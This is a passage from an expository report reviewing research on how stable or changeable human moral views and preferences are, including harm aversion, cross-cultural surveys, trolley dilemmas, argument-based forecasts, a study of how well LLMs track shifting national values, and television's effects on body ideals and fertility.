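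Curry and colleagues also could not measure how strongly people held each rule. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places but less important than group harmony elsewhere. Even people in the same situation can disagree about what a rule requires. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

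None of the seven rules forbids hurting people. Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, objected that anyone who punches a stranger in the face will be in trouble in any community, and that a rule against hitting people may be more central to morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues replied that moral judgments of harm depend on context. They expect people to condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and treat some harm in war or rivalry as neutral. If they are right, every society's rule against harm has exceptions.

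### Pretend violence and real discomfort

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* defines *harm aversion* as a distaste for harming others. It is a feeling, so it could be universal even if no rule against harm is. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) looked for physical signs of it. They asked young adults to hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under his trouser leg), smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a replica gun in his face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a lifelike doll against a table. Everyone knew nobody would be hurt. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third performed similar actions that did not simulate harm, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

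The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance tends to rise when people feel threatened. Just before acting, it rose by 75 units in those about to do the pretend harm, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to do something harmless. The victim was equally safe whether people acted or watched, so Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the act itself as well as to the suffering it causes. The participants' own reports support this conclusion less clearly, because those who acted and those who watched felt about equally bad afterwards. Discomfort also rarely stopped people from acting, as only one of the 108 participants declined to perform any of the actions.

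In a separate experiment, people whose blood vessels reacted more strongly to stressful arithmetic were less willing to approve of pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the others. The correlation was −0.31, so the physical reaction accounted for about a tenth of the differences in judgement. The correlation disappeared when people had to answer yes or no. So even if everyone has an aversion to harm, it may explain only a little of what a particular person thinks is right.

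Cushman and colleagues favour an account in which people partly learn the aversion. A child who pushes another child sees the other cry, and after enough repetitions, pushing feels bad in itself. On this account, the aversion attaches to actions that look and feel like violence. Signing a torture order or pressing a button that releases a bomb may not trigger it, even if the person knows what will follow. If so, an accurate old record of people's horror of stabbing would be weak evidence of how they would feel about harm done through a new technology.

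### What babies prefer

If people learn part of their aversion to harm, slow evolution alone doesn't guarantee that it will last. Defenders of stable traits so have good reason to look for moral feelings in infants, who have had little time to learn. The best-known evidence came from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, who showed infants a character trying and failing to climb a hill. A second character helped it up and a third pushed it down, and the infants preferred the helper. This became a foundational finding for the view that people have a moral sense before they can speak, as Reinecke (2025) explains in *Are babies moral blank slates?*.

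Hamlin's own laboratory and at least one other later repeated the result, but several others failed to. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a later, much larger test by a project called ManyBabies. The researchers fixed their methods in advance and tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the 567 infants whose results they could use, 49.34% preferred the helper, almost exactly what chance would produce. The margin of error is at least about four percentage points, so the result rules out a strong preference but not a slight one. The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

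This seriously weakens the case that moral evaluation is innate, but it does not prove that people learn it. Innate traits can appear years after birth, as adult teeth do. The test also measured whether infants like a helper, while Cushman and colleagues studied people's reluctance to do harm themselves. An infant who shows no preference for a helper may still grow into a child who hates to make others cry.

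An aversion to harm could be stable even if it is learned, provided nearly every child has the experiences that produce it. Children have presumably always pushed each other and seen the results. But its stability would then depend on how children grow up, which AI can change much faster than it can change genes.

### Which harms people excuse

Western law usually treats an accident as less serious than a deliberate injury. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere agree. They read short stories to 322 people in eight small, traditional societies and two Western ones (Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine). In the stories, a character hit someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately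 or had a motive, and in others the character acted by accident or had a reason to avoid the act.

Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher judgement by five. If an accident had an even chance of receiving that harsher judgement, the same act done on purpose would receive it about 83% of the time. The effect was largest for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, and smallest for the food taboo, where it multiplied them by 1.5. It also varied greatly between societies. It was strongest in the two Western ones, and was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa in Fiji, which is in a region where some communities discourage speculation about other people's reasons. With only about 32 people per society, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

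In every society, people were much more lenient towards someone who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit a person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but made no difference on Yasawa. No society was more lenient towards a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it would toughen the victim up.

Societies may differ less over intent than they seem to. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, examined attitudes to incest in Madagascar, where people expect disaster to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community has to repair the damage, as if intent did not matter. But Astuti and Bloch found that Malagasy people understand the role of intent well, even in cases of incest. They are thinking about blame, but also about the more troubling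 question of what incest would mean for society. Someone who rates an accidental poisoning as "very bad" may likewise be thinking more about the village well than about the culprit. People everywhere may therefore be able to take intent into account, even though its effect on their judgements varies between societies.

### Harm far away

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people apply their moral rules equally to all times and places. The researchers described seven wrongs, including wife-beating, rape, theft and bribing a witness, to 237 adults. About 95% of the ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad". They then asked how bad each act would be if a local authority had said it was "not bad", if it had happened long ago, or if it had happened in a distant society.

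In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval significantly softened judgements in four of the societies. The effects were largest in Storozhnitsa and smallest on Yasawa, with Californians in the middle. A later comparison, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, found roughly equal effects in Seoul and Los Angeles.

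People still generally thought the distant acts were wrong. Some of the softening may also come from the method, because the analysis included only acts that a person had first rated as bad or extremely bad, and somebody who starts at "extremely bad" can only become more lenient. Fessler and colleagues also concede that participants may have been reporting what people living at the time would have thought. Even so, the results suggest that moral concern fades gradually with distance, and that it fades at different rates in different societies.

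### One life against five

The strength of the aversion is clearest when causing harm would also prevent harm. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the "loop" version, the diverted trolley also kills one person, but that person's body stops it from reaching the five. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path.

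Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 website visitors about all three versions. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch version, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. This fits with *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, which reports that both Russians and Westerners think it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and worse to harm someone by touching them than without contact.

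The levels varied a good deal, however. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than people in the United States. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, the way a society organises friendship can change how much weight people give the aversion, even if everyone feels it equally.

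About a third of the visitors were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are unreliable as national averages. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that acceptance of such sacrifices is also high among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua.

Awad and colleagues also cite research showing that acceptance of sacrifice in dilemmas like the footbridge has risen steadily over the last few decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. People could easily have kept ranking the three versions in the same order throughout, much as Chinese women still cared more than men about a partner's finances in 2008 although the gap had grown.

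Experience may also change how much people rely on moral rules. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports that this reliance changes depending on how people's earlier decisions turned out.

### When killing is a duty

A society that condemns harm can still accept blood feuds. Curry and colleagues summarise earlier ethnographic surveys, which found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Of 168 societies, 90 considered it legitimate for a family to avenge its dead, and 38 of those considered it a moral duty. One ethnographer wrote that among the Pashtun of northern Pakistan, an unavenged murder stained the honour of the victim's family.

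People in such societies saw the first murder as a terrible wrong, which is why it had to be avenged. In Montenegro, according to an account quoted by Alfano and colleagues, people outside a feud badly wanted peace restored, yet deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. No one measured Montenegrin avengers' physical reactions to killing, such as changes in their blood vessels, so we can only guess that they were reluctant to kill. Families shamed men who failed to kill, which suggests that killing did not come easily, but fear of dying in the attempt would also explain the shaming.

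The feud also shows a weakness in the lists of shared rules. Curry and colleagues classed avenging a relative as an example of helping family, and revenge as an example of reciprocity. An ethnographer's praise for a revenge killing could therefore count as evidence for two universal moral rules, even though most people in Los Angeles would call the same act murder. People in both places value family and reciprocity, but they disagree about whether those values can justify a killing.

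The best candidates for constancy are basic: discomfort at hurting someone at close range, condemnation of unprovoked attacks on people nearby, and leniency towards those who defend themselves. Researchers have tested the last two in very different societies, but the evidence for the first is much narrower. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing places rather than decades, so it supports constancy over time only indirectly. Even societies that share these rules differ on whom the rules protect, how much weight they carry, and most exceptions other than self-defence. For example, a Montenegrin's account of a feud could accurately convey how his great-grandchildren would feel about a murdered brother, but be quite wrong about whether they would want the murderer's cousin killed in return.

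## How fast moral views change and what drives the change

Surveys that repeat a question for decades can show directly how moral views change, which comparisons between societies cannot do. The most useful are the General Social Survey (GSS), conducted in the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey, conducted in a growing number of countries since 1981. Most of the responses predate chatbots, so they show how far moral views drift without chatbots' influence.

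### The fastest changes

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS) dropped the question. If support had fallen to 10% by then, the average American's approval of such a law had fallen by about one standard deviation, or 0.033 standard deviations a year. This calculation assumes that each yes or no answer reflects a degree of approval that is roughly normally distributed across people.

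Views of homosexuality have changed about as fast across much of the world. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, estimated rates of change for 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. Across 92 countries, the odds that a person considers homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every decade. The odds are the share who approve divided by the share who do not. At that pace, approval in a country would rise from 30% to 45% after ten years and 61% after twenty.

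The table gives some of their estimates. The last column shows their rates divided by 1.81, the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve their statistical method assumes, and then by ten to get a yearly figure.

| Is it justifiable? | Countries | Odds of approval multiply each decade by | Standard deviations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 92 | 1.90 | +0.035 |
| Taking soft drugs | 45 | 1.70 | +0.029 |
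| Divorce | 93 | 1.43 | +0.020 |
| Abortion | 93 | 1.27 | +0.013 |
| Parents beating children | 35 | 1.15 | +0.008 |
| Killing in self-defence | 16 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Lying | 38 | 0.93 | −0.004 |
| Adultery | 37 | 0.78 | −0.014 |

Acceptance of homosexuality has changed about seventy times as fast as natural selection would change a trait in the worked example. At that rate, answers that are fifteen years old on average would be off by 0.53 standard deviations.

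Views on killing in self-defence are at the other extreme. Given the margin of error, they drifted by at most about 0.003 a year in either direction, so the same old answers would be off by 0.04 or less. This stability fits the leniency towards self-defence that researchers found in ten very different societies, though only 16 countries have repeated the survey question. Not all attitudes to physical harm are so stable. People became slightly more willing to justify parents beating their children, which one wouldn't expect if a fixed aversion to harm determined their views.

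### Countries moving apart

Countries differ widely from these worldwide averages. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40, including by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

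Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. In their first surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In their latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. Australians' average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistanis' rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. On the seven questions where answers diverged most, averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed, while those for Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive.

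The 141% probably overstates the change. The first survey round covered far fewer countries than the last (11 versus 52 in one analysis), and a wider range of countries would increase the spread even if nobody changed their mind. But Jackson and Medvedev also followed a fixed group of 33 countries, which were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s. They found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

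Growing wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over the same years, the average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

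Moral values drift at different rates in different countries, which undermines the earlier proposal to measure AI's influence by comparing a country full of AI users with a society that AI has barely reached. If researchers had used Hong Kong as the comparison for Canada, they would have attributed Canada's extra rise of 0.10 to whatever Canadians had been exposed to, although chatbots had not yet appeared. Neighbouring countries should make better comparisons, because Jackson and Medvedev found that nearby countries have become more alike even as the world has diverged. But neighbours also tend to adopt new technology at about the same time.

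### Reversals, and how well language models follow change

Moral views sometimes reverse direction, so a developer cannot reliably update an old record by extending the trend. After the economic collapse of the early 1990s, several former Soviet countries turned back towards traditional values and a preoccupation with security, according to research cited in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026).

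Their own study traces 40 countries through survey rounds from about 1999 to 2023. It maps each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Ten countries moved in a steady direction, four barely moved, and six reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The paths of the other twenty were too uncertain to classify.

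The researchers then had four LLMs (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus) estimate how people in each country would answer the survey's questions. When the prompt named a country but no year, the estimates were fairly close to that country's latest position, with an average error of 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where the typical country is 0.40 units from the centre. But the survey round that best matched a model's estimate was often an older one, on average 4.5 years older than the latest round for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude, with the other two models in between.

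Some of that apparent lag may be inaccuracy. No survey round is newer than the latest one, so the method can detect a lag but not a lead, and random errors count as lag. Picking a round at random for each country would produce an average lag of about 1.2 rounds, compared with 0.97 for Claude and 0.67 for Gemini.

The evidence that models underestimate change is stronger. Daryani and colleagues also gave the models the year of each survey and compared the resulting paths with the real ones. For the ten countries that moved steadily, the typical path covered only 45% to 68% of the real distance, depending on the model. In 24 tests across the six reversals, the model's path turned sharply at the right time and covered at least half the real distance only four times. A developer who used one of these models to update an old record would probably correct too little and would usually miss a reversal.

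### New generations and changed minds

A population's average view can change because people change their minds, or because young people with different views replace older people who die, which sociologists call cohort replacement. The cause of the change affects how well old records describe people today. If people keep the views they formed when young, a survey from 2010 still describes the views of participants who are alive.

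Kiley and Vaisey tested this on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the GSS, using groups of Americans who answered the same questions three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Their method estimates how well the first two answers predict the third:

expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people are overall. The important number is φ. If φ is 0.5, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, which suggests that people's answers scatter around a fixed tendency. If people change their minds permanently, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1.

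One example is whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes were only temporary shifts or mistakes, about half, or 129, would give the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence that anyone changed their mind for good.

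Answers to 75 of the 183 questions, or about 40%, showed no sign of lasting change. For most of the rest, lasting change involved less than 1% of people, and it never exceeded 5%. The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that intense public debate led more people than usual to reconsider. On some other questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, lasting change disappeared after age 30.

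A second method gave a similar result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, divided the same material into 536 data sets. Fixed tendencies better explained 71% of the sets, lasting change better explained 16% of them, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured lasting change in every group of interviewees, and they concerned habits (reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars) rather than moral views.

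Each group answered questions over only about four years, and small changes can add up over longer periods. If 1% of people permanently change their minds every two years, all in the same direction, 15% will have changed after thirty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer-running surveys, points to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

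The first method also misses any shift that moves everyone's answers by the same amount in the same direction, because α absorbs the shift and φ stays the same. An AI system that nudged all its users the same way would cause such a shift. The second study partly addresses this problem. A version that allowed no shift in the average still fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably, so such shifts were uncommon between 2006 and 2014, but this is little evidence about the years since.

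Evidence from other countries suggests that how views change depends on the topic. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries. They first predicted people's answers from year of birth alone, then also allowed each generation's views to change over time. For sensitive topics, this improved the predictions only slightly. They suggest that people rarely discuss such topics and so have few occasions to reconsider their views. Attitudes to homosexuality changed more consistently across the eight countries than any others in the study.

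There is also a limit to how fast cohort replacement can change average views. If people count as adults from 18 to 78, newcomers replace about one adult in sixty each year. Even if the newcomers differ from the people they replace by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.017 standard deviations a year. Acceptance of homosexuality has risen twice as fast, so replacement alone could explain the rise only if the youngest and oldest adults differed by about two standard deviations. It is more likely that many people also changed their minds, as the GSS answers on gay rights suggest.

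Where moral views change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, researchers can partly update an old survey. They could take one from 2011, remove the answers of generations that have since died, and still have a fair picture of about three quarters of today's adults. The survey would miss the other quarter, who are now under 33. New evidence about them may reflect AI influence, since many grew up with personalised feeds and the youngest used chatbots at school. Comparing them with their parents would not isolate that influence, because generations differed in their moral views long before AI.

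### Noise and moral change

People contradict themselves about moral questions even within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six cases came up twice in every session.

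Participants went against their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when several considerations favoured each. The rate may be higher among the public, because 1,410 people started the study and those who kept coming back may have been unusually conscientious.

Most of this need not be moral change. Suppose a woman would choose one patient over another nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will then differ 18% of the time, whether she gives them a minute or a month apart, and this is noise because her underlying tendency stays the same. If she instead came to believe that past crimes should not count, her answers would differ little within a session but a good deal between early and late sessions. Noise alone, like the casino gamblers' inconsistency, does not make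 an old record out of date, but a change of mind does if enough people share it.

Keswani and colleagues found some sign of real change. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. But the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, so time explained very little of the difference. Whether or not it reflects real change, inconsistency makes a person's choices harder to predict. When the researchers trained AI models on each person's choices, one common type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

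Even a steady change in someone's answers does not reveal its cause. Some participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. An assistant should ignore changes caused by fatigue but respect the second kind, which would be a legitimate change in values, yet both can lead to the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. Old surveys present the same difficulty because they seldom recorded why people held their views.

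### Do stable concerns drive changing opinions?

Defenders of stable traits can accept all this change if something constant drives it. The most developed account of this is moral argument theory, from Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and his colleagues. It holds that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness and, in later versions, liberty. Mainly conservatives respond to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. People can credibly use only certain arguments for a given position. For example, supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents appeal to purity and authority. The position better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty has an "argument advantage".

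The theory predicts that this position will spread, first among liberals and then among conservatives. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold it, and p its share of the whole population. After a little rearranging, the changes in each period are

change in l = k[(p − l) + a × l × (1 − p)]

change in c = k(p − c).

k depends on how often people hear arguments and how easily those arguments persuade them, and a is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1. Both groups drift towards the average opinion p, but liberals also shift towards support because they discount many of the opposing arguments. Suppose half the population is liberal, k is 0.1, a is 0.5 and both groups start evenly divided. In the first period, support rises from 50% to 51.25% among liberals and does not change among conservatives. This raises the overall average, so conservative support begins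 to rise in the next period.

In this model, only opinions change, while people's underlying moral concerns and the arguments stay the same. If the model is right, old records of what moves people could remain accurate even after records of their opinions go out of date.

Strimling and his colleagues first tested the idea on 74 issues. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the idea can explain why support for gay rights grew so quickly and why opinion moves more slowly on euthanasia and banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments. In the study of 94 societies, 965 people in the United States and Greece judged which arguments could support each side of 33 issues. The correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.63, so the theory accounts for about 40% of the variation in speed between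 issues.

The group has also made forecasts, which are a harder test. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) first checked how well GSS data up to 2010 would have predicted American opinion on 63 issues in 2018. Assuming no change gave a typical error of 6.7 percentage points. Extending past trends reduced it to 5.3, and using argument advantage reduced it to 4.5. This suggests a way to update records from a clean window without relying on recent opinion polls, though people had rated the arguments years after 2010.

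They then published predictions before the next GSS data came out. The theory correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of 60 issues, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the typical error was 5.4 points, hardly better than the 5.7 from assuming no change. The largest errors were on free speech for people who advocate military rule or racism, the treatment of Black Americans, and the police. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had probably shifted these views in ways that no theory of gradual change could have predicted. Without the 14 issues tied to those events, the theory got the direction right 76% of the time. The pandemic also forced the GSS to switch from interviews to an online survey, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent change may not be real.

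The forecasts show that change in moral opinion is partly predictable, but they don't establish that stable concerns drive it. People rated the arguments recently, after much of the change had happened. They may associate gay rights with fairness because campaigners spent decades making that case. In 1950, many people might have associated homosexuality with harm instead. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether such ratings stay the same over time. If they change, an accurate record of how much people cared about fairness in 1950 would not show what they would later consider unfair.

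People's moral concerns may also have changed. The theory assumes that the share of people who respond only to harm, fairness and liberty stays about the same for a few decades. But research cited by Strimling and colleagues links a secure childhood to greater reliance on harm and fairness, so rising prosperity could gradually increase that share. Declining respect for authority and tradition would produce much the same pattern. Positions better supported by authority, loyalty and purity lost ground about as reliably (a correlation of −0.65) as positions better supported by harm, fairness and liberty gained it. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the survey data.

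A persuasion experiment gives the theory more direct support. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. The results supported the idea that arguments from care and fairness can persuade people across the political spectrum, while other moral arguments work mainly on conservatives. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

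### Where the harm-and-fairness account falls short

The theory works outside the United States, though less evenly. Strimling and colleagues randomly split the societies they studied into two halves 300 times, and the pattern of change in one half always resembled the pattern in the other, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95. Opinions also moved faster in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and purity. This could explain part of the divergence between countries, because countries that move in the same direction at different speeds grow further apart, as Canada and Hong Kong did.

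Differences in speed cannot explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more, or why six countries on the cultural map reversed direction. The theory also requires people to discuss the issues, as Strimling told Nautilus, which names China and Russia as places where good arguments may not prevail. Poorer countries are underrepresented in the surveys, so the theory is least well tested where it seems least likely to hold.

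Opinion on some issues did not change as the argument advantage would predict. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour the view that parents should not beat their children, yet approval of beating rose. The accepting side had a slight argument advantage on adultery, but people became less tolerant of it. Neither side had an advantage on whether it is acceptable to keep money one has found, but acceptance rose almost as fast as acceptance of divorce.

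Stable intuitions cannot fully explain these cases. According to moral foundations theory, which Strimling's group draws on, concerns about authority, purity, harm and fairness all have evolutionary roots. Deference to superiors was also among the seven rules that anthropologists' records suggest every society approves of. If people everywhere have inherited all of these concerns, inheritance alone cannot determine which will prevail. Australians and Pakistanis presumably have the same capacity to value obedience, but over four decades it became less important in Australia and more important in Pakistan.

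The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Fairness strongly favours giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, so the theory predicts rapidly growing support. Instead, the odds of support fell by about a fifth every decade across 25 countries. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this happened because the number of migrants had grown and people worried about the economic and social consequences. People may have cared about fairness as much as ever but changed their answer because the situation had changed. To predict that from an old record, a researcher would have needed to know how many migrants were coming and how people would react to them.

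## Whether media and AI can change what people want within years

Moral opinions changed quickly before chatbots existed, so fast-changing opinions do not prove that AI can alter what people fear, desire and recoil from. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, too recently for researchers to test its effects directly over decades. Television is older and reached some villages years before their neighbours, so researchers can compare villages that had it with villages that did not.

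### Television and the ideal body

Attraction is again a fair test because natural selection probably shaped it. On the Caribbean coast of Nicaragua, the government has been extending the electricity grid to remote villages one by one, so communities with similar farming and fishing differed greatly in how much television they watched. People there had no magazines and very little internet access. In *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness*, Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues asked 299 people in seven of these villages to rate photographs of 50 women, then used the ratings to work out which body mass index (BMI) each person liked best. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and the healthy range for Europeans is roughly 18.5 to 25.

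People who watched more television preferred thinner women, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and schooling. Watching about 3.4 hours a week rather than an hour or less predicted a preferred BMI one point lower, as did four more years of school. The effect is modest, since on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, people whose viewing was one standard deviation higher preferred bodies 0.18 standard deviations thinner. People who watched more also preferred a narrower waist relative to the hips, but not relative to the bust. Local people showed little interest in breasts, so viewers may not have noticed this feature of the women on screen.

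Heavy television viewers may differ from their neighbours in other ways, so the researchers tested the same 31 people in one village two or three times between 2014 and 2017. People tended to prefer thinner bodies when they had recently watched more television, but the result was borderline statistically significant. Most of them watched television only when they travelled, so the trip itself could have been the cause.

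An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In two villages with little television, 71 people adjusted a computer-generated woman until she looked ideal to them. They then spent about fifteen minutes picking favourites from pairs of photographs, which showed either thin fashion models or plus-size ones, and adjusted the figure again. Those who had seen plus-size models now chose a figure with a BMI about 1.8 points higher than those who had seen thin models did (0.49 standard deviations). The uncertainty ranges from almost no difference to about twice that. Boothroyd and colleagues did not test how long the shift lasted. Laboratory research on faces suggests such shifts last anywhere from a few minutes to a week, so they suspect that people's ideals change because of continuous exposure.

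A few years of television may have changed how girls in Fiji wanted to look. Fijians traditionally admired large bodies and encouraged hearty appetites. In 1995, within a month of television's arrival in one province, Anne Becker and her team surveyed 63 schoolgirls, and in 1998 they surveyed 65 others at the same schools. The share whose answers suggested disordered eating rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. None of the girls surveyed in 1995 said they made themselves vomit to control their weight, but seven of those surveyed in 1998 did.

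If the underlying tendency follows a bell curve, it rose by about 0.6 standard deviations in three years. That is about 0.2 a year, more than five times as fast as acceptance of homosexuality has grown. Because the study included so few girls, the true three-year rise could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 standard deviations. The study also had no comparison group without television, and Fiji's economy was changing at the same time.

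In a larger survey in 2007, Becker, Fay and colleagues questioned 523 girls whose access to television varied widely (*Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji*, 2011). Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, a girl's own viewing did not predict eating problems, but access among her friends and schoolmates was associated with 1.6 times the odds of a high score for them. This is a correlation, and such access may partly reflect how modern a girl's surroundings were. But if media influence does spread through friends, comparing users of a technology with non-users will underestimate its effect, because the non-users have friends who use it. The same would apply to comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't.

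Other communities show similar shifts. *Influence of aesthetic beauty models on body image in indigenous communities*, a review of research in Latin America, describes a study of the Qom of Argentina in which the figures people considered healthy were thinner in 2019 than in 2010. The review also notes findings that television may affect rural Nicaraguan women's ideal proportions more than their ideal size. Boothroyd and colleagues followed people over time and found the reverse, with some change in preferred size and none in shape. The evidence that media can change body ideals is therefore fairly good, but nobody can yet predict which part of an ideal will change, or by how much.

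### Soap operas, cable and the family

Television may also have changed what people want from family life. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) used survey data collected from 180 Indian villages in three successive years. Cable television arrived in 21 of the villages during the second or third year. In the year their village got cable, women became less tolerant of wife-beating, less keen on having sons and more independent, and fewer were pregnant, compared with women elsewhere.

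Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and got mostly the same numbers, but raised serious doubts about them. Cable had no effect on women without schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. The survey asked whether a husband could beat his wife for any of six reasons, and cable had no effect on the answers for three of them. The largest effect was on a question that the original article misdescribed as being about a wife whose family failed to provide expected gifts. It was actually about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. Without that question, the effect on tolerance of beating shrank and was barely significant. Cable had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating for all six reasons. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warned that the data are too limited to detect small effects reliably, so some of the positive findings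 may be flukes.

The evidence from Brazil is stronger because it covers the whole country over two decades and records what people did rather than what they told an interviewer. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied the spread of Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas. In 115 of these soaps, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one, while Brazilian women in 1970 were having nearly six on average.

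Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. In the 2008 version of the paper, coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6%, roughly as much as two more years of schooling. Births fell only after the signal arrived. The drop was 11% for women aged 35 to 44 and insignificant for those under 25, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. Parents in covered areas also named children after soap characters. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births, which suggests that Globo's stories mattered, not just access to television.

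Still, Brazil's birth rate halved between 1970 and 1991, and a 6% effect would account for only about an eighth of that fall, even if every woman had gone from no coverage to full coverage. The data contain no evidence that Brazilians came to feel less desire or less tenderness towards babies. They may just have changed their idea of how large a normal family is.

### What remains after talking to a chatbot

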